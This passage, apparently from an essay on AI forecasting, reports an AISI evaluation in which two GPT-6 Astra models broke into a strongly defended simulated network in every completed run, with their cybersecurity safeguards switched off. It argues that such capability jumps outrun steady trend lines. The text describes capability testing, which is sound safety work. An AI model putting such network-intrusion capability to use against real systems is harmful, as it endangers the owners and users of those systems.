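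Three months after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a simulated network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get from them.

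A jump like this does not fit a smooth curve with a steady doubling time. On the day a company switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, months of reassuring data about the older model and a schedule set for it would both have been badly out of date.
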